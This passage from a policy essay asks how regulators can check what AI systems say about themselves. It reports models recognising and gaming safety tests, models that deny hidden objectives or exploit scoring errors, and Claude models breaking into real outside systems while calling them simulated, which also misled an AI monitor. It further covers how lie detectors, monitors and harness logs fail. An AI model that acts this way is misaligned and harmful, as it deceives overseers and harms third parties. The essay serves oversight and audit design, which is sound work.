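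This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and written reasoning is not the same as an answer to an assessor. A regulator doesn't train the model, but the provider does, and it also chooses which version to submit. Suppose it has five versions of the CV screener, one of which admits to some bias when asked. If an admission leads to refusal, the provider will submit one of the other four, even if the version that admits bias ranks applicants most fairly. This selection favours models that don't admit bias, even if no one trains them to lie.

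Penalizing false denials might work better than penalizing admissions, but it also has risks. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, the model learned from examples collected in advance, and a strong constraint kept the model close to its original behaviour. A regulator who wanted to penalize false denials would therefore need tests that catch most of them, and a regulator with such tests would have little need to rely on the model's denials.

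It is safer to base the certificate on the measured rankings. If the screener admitted bias, the assessor would test it with paired applications and certify it if it passed, despite the admission. The assessor would have to run the same test on screeners that deny bias, or an admission would still mean extra delay and expense for the provider. Aviation and medicine face a similar problem with people, and protect some of those who report their own mistakes.

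A provider could still avoid awkward admissions by never asking its model anything. To prevent this, a technical standard could prescribe a set of questions and require the provider to submit all the answers alongside the test results.

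## Can tests of behaviour or of a model's internals check what it says?

The most direct way to check the CV screener's denial of bias is to give it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If an assessor runs 2,000 pairs and the screener shortlists 31% of the applications under one set of names and 26% under the other, the names are affecting its decisions, despite its denial.

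Behavioural tests work best on questions like this, where the requirement concerns a rate, it is clear what counts as a failure, and the test items look just like the product's ordinary work. An assessor can measure error rates in the same way, or count how often the screener credits applicants with a degree they don't have.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a failure never occurs in n independent trials, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 2,000 trials without a failure, that limit is 0.15%, which would still allow 1,500 failures in a million applications. Tests also cover only the conditions somebody thought to include.

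Another weakness is that some models can tell a test from ordinary use. A test is useful because it could contradict what the model says. But a model that recognises an assessment may give the reassuring answer and also behave well until the assessment ends. Its statements and the test results would then agree, and both would be misleading.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is now common in leading models. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audits, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts,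 against 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that it is hard to tell from the card whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested would miss many cases where it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model mentioned suspecting a test 0.8% of the time, while measurements of its internals found an unmentioned suspicion 6.5% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and real use, at least at some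 layers.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages about being tested raised o3's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

OpenAI's more recent comparison had different results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in production. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions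 moved the results in opposite directions.

So a model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than its recognition that it is being tested. This might help explain the results of a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed part of the test's objective as well as its existence. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

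*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The paper also cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

The assessor of a CV screener can largely avoid this difficulty by submitting the two versions of an application on different days, each in a batch of ordinary CVs, so that nothing about them suggests a test. The assessor can also compare the results with the screener's shortlisting rates in live use. Where a test has to look unusual, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models recognise it. A test for a hidden aim nearly always looks unusual, because the assessor has to invent a situation in which the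 model could gain something by misbehaving.

### Models that called the real internet a simulation

Models can also mistake real conditions for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and it later found a fourth. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error meant that they did. In two of the incidents, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the systems it had reached were simulated.

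Anthropic first reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", since the only basis for them was what Claude had said. By then it had checked the belief stated by one of the models, Mythos 5, in several ways:

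- Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself. They judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.
- It interrupted the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might be doing real harm. The model acknowledged this in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note.
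- It reran one step with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case.
- It used a tool that translates activations into text. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation suggested that it was real.

The reruns are the most informative of these checks because they don't rely on the model's word. Weakening the model's belief that it was in a simulation did not change its conduct, as it should have if the belief was driving that conduct. The belief still had some influence. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never took the harmful step by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The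 translated activations are weaker evidence because the translation tool can produce false details, and Anthropic calls its internal evidence inconclusive. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

In another incident, an internal research model gave a more complicated kind of false assurance. Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it then carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated. The promise seems to have been sound, because the model stopped every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, but it misjudged when the promise applied. A CV screener could likewise sincerely state that it would never reject a qualified applicant over ethnicity, and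 still tend to judge applicants of certain ethnicities unqualified.

The models' explanations also weakened one of Anthropic's checks. An AI monitor that read the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. An assessor who uses an AI model to review transcripts should therefore run the review both with and without the audited model's explanations.

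Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed any risk of misconduct this severe, because none of them combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models misbehaved only when they had stated that the environment was simulated, and in this test it was. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

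### Testing lie detectors

When a model knows that its answer is false, its activations may differ from those behind an honest answer, and a detector might pick up the difference. Three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined this possibility in *Did you lie?*, published in June 2026. They compared four detectors:

1. A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation, including the written reasoning, and rates its confidence that the model is lying.
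2. The Apollo probe reads activations while the model gives its answer. The researchers train it on factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive.
3. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at the moment it answers yes or no. The detector ignores the answer itself.
4. The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks for a pattern in how probable the model makes each "yes" and "no".

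The researchers first tried the detectors on prompted lying. They asked 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions and told them to answer either honestly or falsely. All four detectors worked fairly well, and they tended to do better on more capable models.

A regulator is more concerned about lies that a model learned in training. To imitate these, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One organism treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gives wrong answers to mathematics questions, but only those in English.

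The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 |

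A detector could score 0.65 by catching 40% of lies and correctly passing 90% of honest answers. That might justify a closer look at a product, but a regulator could hardly grant or refuse a certificate based on that score.

Part of the fall comes from where the researchers set the threshold for calling something a lie. On trained lying, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time, so a better threshold might recover some accuracy. The researchers set theirs using ordinary conversations, as an assessor would probably have to do. The probe's developers had earlier reported catching at least 96% of lies in one dataset, but the figure fell to 73.2% when the researchers corrected an apparent error in how the published code set the threshold.

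### Two hopes, and a circular problem

*Did you lie?* distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit, which only requires it to pick up something related to lying, such as misbehaviour in general. The "strong hope" is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% probability that the model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. The researchers consider the strong hope well out of reach and the weak hope still plausible.

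For an assessor, the strong hope corresponds to an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks a property such as a hidden aim. Even a perfect lie detector might not establish this, because a model unaware of its own aim would pass without lying.

Testing any lie detector is also circular. Researchers need models that are definitely lying, but a false statement may simply be a mistake. To rule that out, they must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test the detector only on models whose lies leave some trace, which excludes the models that would be most dangerous because their lies leave none.

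The researchers dealt with this by building organisms that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning, then checking whether those beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. For example, they asked the organism that believes the user is a woman to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. The French verb has to match the speaker's gender, and the organism used the feminine form. In such tests, 78% of the time, the organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the gender they had learned. But this choice of organisms favoured the judge that reads the reasoning, because every lie came from a model whose reasoning revealed it. The judge scored 0.82, and would probably score lower on models that don't state such beliefs in their reasoning.

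Many earlier tests may not have involved lying. Researchers examined seven families of openly available model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw) and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gave false answers about itself even before anyone had given it a flaw. It wrongly said yes to four of 22 questions about its aims and training, including whether it had a hidden objective, and to three of 11 questions about sandbagging. Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made no such errors on the 11 sandbagging questions.

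A version of Llama that did have a hidden objective, to exploit errors in the systems that score answers, was no more reliable. It admitted to having a hidden objective but denied being trained to exploit those errors. It also denied having a secret objective, but said yes when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world.

### Auditing games and AuditBench

Auditing games avoid part of the circularity. One team builds models, some with a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find which ones have it. If the flaw lies in what the models do, nobody has to establish what they believe. A game can also test the second team's tools against models that the first team has trained to evade them.

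AuditBench makes this kind of exercise repeatable. It contains 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on these models.

Even with the adapter, which did better than the other tools, an AI agent missed about four flaws in ten. That is good enough for finding flaws, but not for concluding that a model has none. All 56 models have a flaw, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

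AuditBench's developers confirmed that the models behave as intended, but *Did you lie?* points out that they didn't check whether the models know about their flaws. So if a lie detector fails on one of these models, the detector may be poor or there may be no lie to detect. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained for a 2025 auditing game is a better subject. It learned to exploit certain errors in the system that scored its answers, then exploited others that its training had not covered. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim, which it refused to confess.

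### What access each check needs

An outside assessor can use a method only if the provider supplies the necessary access. For the checks discussed so far, that means roughly the following:

| Check | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Paired applications | Queries to the finished product |
| The same question in different wordings | Queries, and ideally control of the system prompt |
| Whether training taught the denial | Documents and training data |
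| A judge that reads the reasoning | The model's full written reasoning |
| The unrelated-questions classifier | The probabilities behind each "yes" and "no" |
| Probes | Activations |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | The ability to change activations during a test |
| An introspection adapter | The model's weights, or a way to fine-tune it |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups evaluators' access to a model into three levels. Black-box access allows an evaluator to send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as output probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the ability to inspect activations and fine-tune the model. At each level, evaluators also need information about the model and enough time. Apollo Research and the UK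 AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues matched grey-box access to what the Code calls "the state of the art" and white-box access to what it calls "more innovative" processes, while noting that these standards may change. By May, Apollo Research was arguing that white-box access had become necessary for state-of-the-art tests of whether people could lose control of a model.

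Apollo Research argues that a model's behaviour and reasoning are not enough to assess it, because the model could recognise a test and behave well for that reason without mentioning the test in its reasoning. It says evaluators should therefore be able to read the model's activations and use any method the developer has for suppressing evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

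Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from better access, but the argument is good where the concern is hidden aims. Apollo goes too far in telling evaluators to assume that awareness always affects the results of black-box tests. Hsu and Arnesen's models did not behave significantly differently when told that they were in an evaluation. The probes in *Did you lie?* had full access to activations and still missed most of what they were meant to detect or raised false alarms, which is also a reason not to expect too much from activations.

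Charnock and colleagues mention several risks of deeper access: leaks of trade secrets, misuse of a model without its safeguards, and demands on the developer's staff. They think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, as other industries do. Assessors seldom need deeper access to a CV screener, because its most important test requires only queries.

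### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Evidence from a model's internals can make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. Yoo varied the supporting evidence while keeping the passage and instructions the same. For some reports, Qwen could use interpretability readings from a second small model, Gemma 2 2B. In a control condition, Yoo supplied readings from a different passage without telling Qwen.

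The auditor cited the wrong readings almost as often as the right ones, 9.65 times per report compared with 10.13. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

The auditor's conclusions were often right because it could read the passage itself, not because it relied on the internal evidence. An audit for a hidden aim would have no such passage. Both models are small and the task was to interpret policy texts, so a stronger auditor might do better. A notified body could test whether an auditor relies on the internal readings by replacing them with readings from another product. If the report still reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence, the original readings did not support it.

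### Who produced the second piece of evidence?

It can be hard to tell how separate a second source of evidence about an AI system is from the first. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit would get 0 if the auditor used the provider's own model to check the system's account of itself, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor.

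Shared components matter because they can lead a model and its reviewer to miss the same faults. If each misses a given kind of fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 0.1, that is 1% if the misses are uncorrelated and 10% if they always coincide, in which case the reviewer catches nothing the model missed.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, the probability that both auditors miss the fault is about 5%. Adding more judges would hardly help, because n judges with correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 2.3 when ρ is 0.44. Those judges were rating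 text, however, and auditors' errors might be more or less correlated.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would find. In their calculation, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the audited system finds far fewer than an in-house team with different technology and tamper-proof records. The inputs are assumptions, so the percentages have no empirical basis, but the result is a reason to consider more than who employs the auditor. The paired test has another advantage here, because a simple script that counts shortlisted applications has no model in common with the CV screener.

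Logs need the same scrutiny, because a model acting as an agent runs inside a harness, the software that carries out its actions and usually writes the record of what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 such systems and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A digital seal doesn't solve this, because it shows only that nobody has changed the record since it was sealed. When the researchers made one harness write false records, the seal still passed verification every time.

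Careful reading doesn't reliably check what a model says either. Researchers gave three AI examiners records of agent runs from five harnesses. The examiners identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words. The best examiner recognised about half of the records that the researchers had altered, and a panel of people recognised 37%.

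Detection improved when the researchers separately logged the traffic between harness and model and compared that log with the harness's own record. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. One widely used harness had left rejected replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

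Suppose the CV screener reports that it read all 300 applications, and its log shows the same. If the screener's own software wrote the log and left out the files that failed to open, the log would look complete even though some applications were never read. The employer's applicant database could separately record which files the screener requested. Neither record would show why the screener rejected anyone.

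## When do regulators accept a company's word about itself?

Regulators cannot watch every factory, ledger or engine, so they rely heavily on what companies declare about themselves. Financial auditors, tax authorities, notified bodies for medical devices and vehicle regulators all accept such declarations as evidence. Nuclear inspectors, who face much the same problem, accept them from states. These bodies differ in how much independent evidence they also require, and most began to require more after a false declaration came to light.

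### Financial audit and the letter managers sign

A listed company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them. The auditor questions staff during the audit and, at the end, asks the managers to sign a letter confirming what they have said. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for these audits.

Under the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, answers from a company's staff are never enough by themselves to show that a financial control works. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence. Collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, so the CV screener's 500 denials would still be inadequate. *AS 1105* also warns that staff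 may follow a procedure differently while an auditor is watching, much as an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test (evaluation awareness).

AS 2805, in PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, covers the management representation letter, which the chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign. The auditor must obtain the letter even when tests have found nothing wrong, but it is "not a substitute" for those tests. If something prevents the auditor from carrying out a necessary test, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, even if managers have given assurances on the matter. If a statement in the letter conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must investigate and consider whether the managers' other statements are still reliable. A refusal to sign is ordinarily enough to make the auditor give no opinion or withdraw from the audit.

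FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), the UK and Ireland edition of the international standard on these letters, gives some reasons for requiring them even though they prove so little. An auditor can check the documents that managers have handed over, but cannot conclude that they have handed over everything relevant without asking them. An auditor may also need to ask what the company intends. The value of an investment in the accounts may depend on whether the company means to keep it, and there may be no document that settles this. Managers may also check a statement more carefully if they are asked to put it in writing.

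Even on these points the letter is not enough. To assess a stated intention, the auditor may consider whether the company has carried out its past intentions, why it chose this course, whether it can follow through, and whether anything found in the audit contradicts the stated intention. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), a later Irish edition, still treats the managers' statements as necessary evidence that is insufficient alone.

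In the American letter, managers confirm, among other things, that they have told the auditor about all side agreements. The case of Enron, an energy company, shows why this matters. Enron had kept a partnership called Chewco off its balance sheet, which accounting rules allowed only if outside investors had put at least 3% of the partnership's capital at risk. Under a side agreement, Enron itself had in effect secured part of that money. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, said Enron had never disclosed the agreement. When it emerged in 2001, Enron had to correct several years of accounts, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

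The PCAOB describes "spectacular audit failures" as the background to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act required managers to assess their company's financial controls every year and the auditor to report on that assessment. In 2007, the PCAOB dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment, and auditors now give an opinion on the controls themselves.

Stricter rules still depend on auditors being willing to doubt their clients. Auditing standards require them to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. But *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, an October 2022 statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that inspections consistently found weaknesses in how auditors applied this scepticism.

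### Tax and the value of a second report

American taxpayers calculate their own income tax, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns. For some kinds of income, however, the IRS also receives a report from someone else, such as an employer reporting wages or a bank reporting interest. A self-employed plumber paid by householders may be the only person who reports that income.

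Taxpayers report their income much more accurately when third parties report it too. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the IRS's estimates for tax years 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers misreported about 1% of income where there was substantial third-party reporting, and about 55% where there was little or none.

These figures are old, but there are no newer ones. The IRS (2024) has projected unpaid tax for 2022, but the projection largely assumes that taxpayers behaved as they had in the 2014–2016 audits. The update due in autumn 2025 did not appear (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in mid-November that the 2022 projection was still the most recent.

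Third-party reports do not explain the whole difference between 1% and 55%. The 1% rate is mostly for wages, and employers also withhold tax on wages, so a taxpayer gains less from a false return. Where third parties report income but do not withhold tax, the IRS estimated misreporting at 6% for the same years. Self-employed people also have more complicated accounts and make more mistakes. The IRS does not have the data to separate mistakes from evasion.

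The errors are mostly in one direction. In audits for 2014 and 2015, GAO found that about 65% of sole proprietors had understated their business income, by an average of $13,500, while 7.5% had overstated it, by an average of $3,500. Purely innocent errors would probably have been more balanced. Blandfort's models similarly predicted too little misbehaviour for themselves.

Audits miss a great deal too. Examiners found individual underreporting worth $145 billion a year in tax. The IRS raised this to $278 billion by estimating what the best examiner would have found in every case. Even the higher figure leaves out whatever no examiner would notice. A pilot suggests that this omission matters, because specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems than the usual examiners did on the same returns.

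Since then, the government has extended third-party reporting in one area and cut it back in another. Brokers who hold digital assets for customers must report the proceeds of sales made since the start of 2025 and, for certain sales since the start of 2026, what the customer originally paid (IRS, 2024). But Congress relaxed the rules for payment platforms, which now have to report a seller's receipts only if they exceed $20,000 and come from more than 200 transactions (IRS, 2025). An effective check can therefore lose political support if it burdens enough people.

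The United States therefore leaves a lot of income unverified and accepts the losses. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the losses from fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion a year.

### Breast implants and the visits that PIP expected

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, as the notified body to assess its quality system. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheaper industrial silicone that did not meet quality requirements.

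Elisabeth Schmitt had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sought €40,000 in damages from TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Het Hof van Justitie heeft uitspraak gedaan in de zaak over borstimplantaten* (2017). TÜV had visited PIP eight times in ten years, each time with advance notice, and had not examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone, according to a summary of the case by Brick Court Chambers, a set of barristers.

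The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that the device directive then in force imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017) infers from this a "duty to be alert" as part of a general obligation to act with due diligence.

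A duty that begins only when evidence appears gives little protection against a company that controls what the notified body sees. What the notified body saw on announced visits matched PIP's paperwork because PIP had prepared both. The silicone supplier's invoices would have been better evidence, because the supplier had no part in the approval.

The EU changed the rules soon afterwards with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021. As adopted, the regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, in addition to regular audits. During these visits, they must normally test a sample of the devices or of the production process against the approved documentation.

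The AI Act provides for periodic audits by notified bodies but does not mention unannounced ones. A provider of facial recognition could therefore know when an audit was coming, and might prepare a version of its system for it. A notified body could guard against this by testing the version customers use.

### Volkswagen and the car that recognised its test

Until 2017, car makers in the EU had to show only in a laboratory that a new model met the limits on nitrogen oxides. The car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. The United States also relied on laboratory tests. Manufacturers there ran most of the tests themselves and had to disclose any software that made the emission controls less effective in ordinary driving.

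Volkswagen did not disclose that its diesel cars had software to detect emissions tests, using signals such as speed, steering wheel position and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to measure diesel emissions on American roads, and in 2013 they drove three cars with portable measuring equipment in the back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment or the route was unlikely to explain the Volkswagen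 results.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted far too much. Volkswagen admitted to the software only in September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published their results, when the regulators were threatening not to approve its next models. The company had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017, it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

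Since September 2017, new models in the EU must also pass an emissions test on public roads. The car carries portable measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The EU initially allowed road emissions to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because road measurements are less precise. Another law, in force since 2020, requires national authorities to test cars already on sale and allows the European Commission to impose fines of up to €30,000 per car.

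Cars also provide a rare example of regulators accepting a product's report about itself. Since the 1990s, new cars in the United States have had an on-board diagnostic system that monitors the emission controls and turns on a warning light when a part fails. Many states read this system at periodic inspections instead of measuring the exhaust. They have some reason to trust it, because California's rules require manufacturers to fit worn or faulty parts to test vehicles and show that the warning appears.

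Volkswagen's diesels passed these inspections because no part had failed. The software was working as Volkswagen intended, and the diagnostics weren't designed to report that.

A regulator could demand a similar demonstration for the CV screener. The provider would train copies of it to favour certain applicants and check whether the copies' answers about bias changed. The screener's own denial of bias would carry some weight only if those answers changed, and then only for biases like those the provider had planted.

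### Nuclear safeguards and what Iraq left out

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. A model agreement from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, sets out how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise. Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the state's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

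The agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. But routine inspections took place where the state had declared material, so inspectors could confirm that the declaration was correct but not that it was complete.

Iraq took advantage of this. It gave a largely accurate account of the nuclear material at its Tuwaitha research centre, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but that account covered only a small part of what Iraq was doing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

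In 1997, the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol to address this. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust, since particles too small to see can reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby.

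The IAEA words its annual findings according to what it has been able to check. For a state with only the older agreement, it concludes that the *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If a state also has the protocol in force and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. An assessor could likewise certify that the CV screener showed "no difference above one percentage point in the office jobs tested", rather than "no bias".

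The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state that wanted to hide something could decline to join or later stop cooperating.

### What explains how much checking regulators demand

| What the party declares | What is at stake | How easily an outsider can check | The claim that is hardest to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's accounts | Investors' money | Fairly easily for recorded transactions | There are no undisclosed agreements |
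| Wages | A small sum per taxpayer | Very easily, from the employer's report | Few, since the employer reports the amount |
| Income from self-employment | A small sum per taxpayer | With difficulty | There is no other income |
| The content of a medical device | Patients' health | Easily, with a sample taken without warning | Every device matches the approved design |
| A car's emissions | Public health | Easily on the road | No software changes the result in tests |
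| A state's nuclear material | War | With great difficulty | There is no undeclared material |

Most of the false declarations were false because they left something out. Enron omitted a side agreement, Volkswagen its software, and Iraq most of its programme. What they did declare could be accurate. An inspector can confirm that something is present by finding it once, but can confirm that it is absent only by searching everywhere it could be. This is why the Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places instead of having them measure the declared material more often.

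Regulators can measure whether the CV screener's denial of bias is true once they have a margin and a list of jobs to test it on. A denial of a hidden aim is harder to test, which makes it closer to Iraq's declaration.

Regulators don't become more trusting just because something is hard to check. Self-employed income and undeclared uranium are both hard to find, yet the IRS accepts most tax returns without an audit, while the IAEA has sought increasingly intrusive powers. The obvious reason is that much less is at stake in a single false tax return, which costs the government a few thousand dollars.

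Regulators also consider a company's incentive to misstate, but they seldom know how strong it is in a given case, so they mostly apply the same rules to everyone. An honest manufacturer spends some time and money on a road test, but the regulator doesn't have to guess which manufacturer is dishonest.

Penalties seem to matter less than the chance of discovery. An employee and a self-employed plumber face broadly the same penalties for a false tax return, yet taxpayers misreport far more of the income that no third party reports to the tax authority. Withholding and honest mistakes explain part of this gap, but penalties are unlikely to. The risk of severe punishment if caught did not deter Enron's executives, PIP's founder or Volkswagen's managers, several of whom went to prison.

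These five fields are not a representative sample, and their rules partly reflect politics. Several became strict only after a scandal, so their earlier leniency is poor evidence that self-attestation was safe. The payment-platform rules show that a government may also drop a useful check because it is unpopular.

### Where the comparison with a model breaks down

Experience in these fields applies directly to the provider's declaration that its CV screener complies with the law, but only by analogy to the screener's answers about itself.

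Managers who sign an audit letter can be prosecuted if they knowingly lie, and they can search the company's records before they sign. A model that answers an assessor's question cannot be fined, imprisoned or put under oath, and it has no records to check unless it has been given access to its past rankings.

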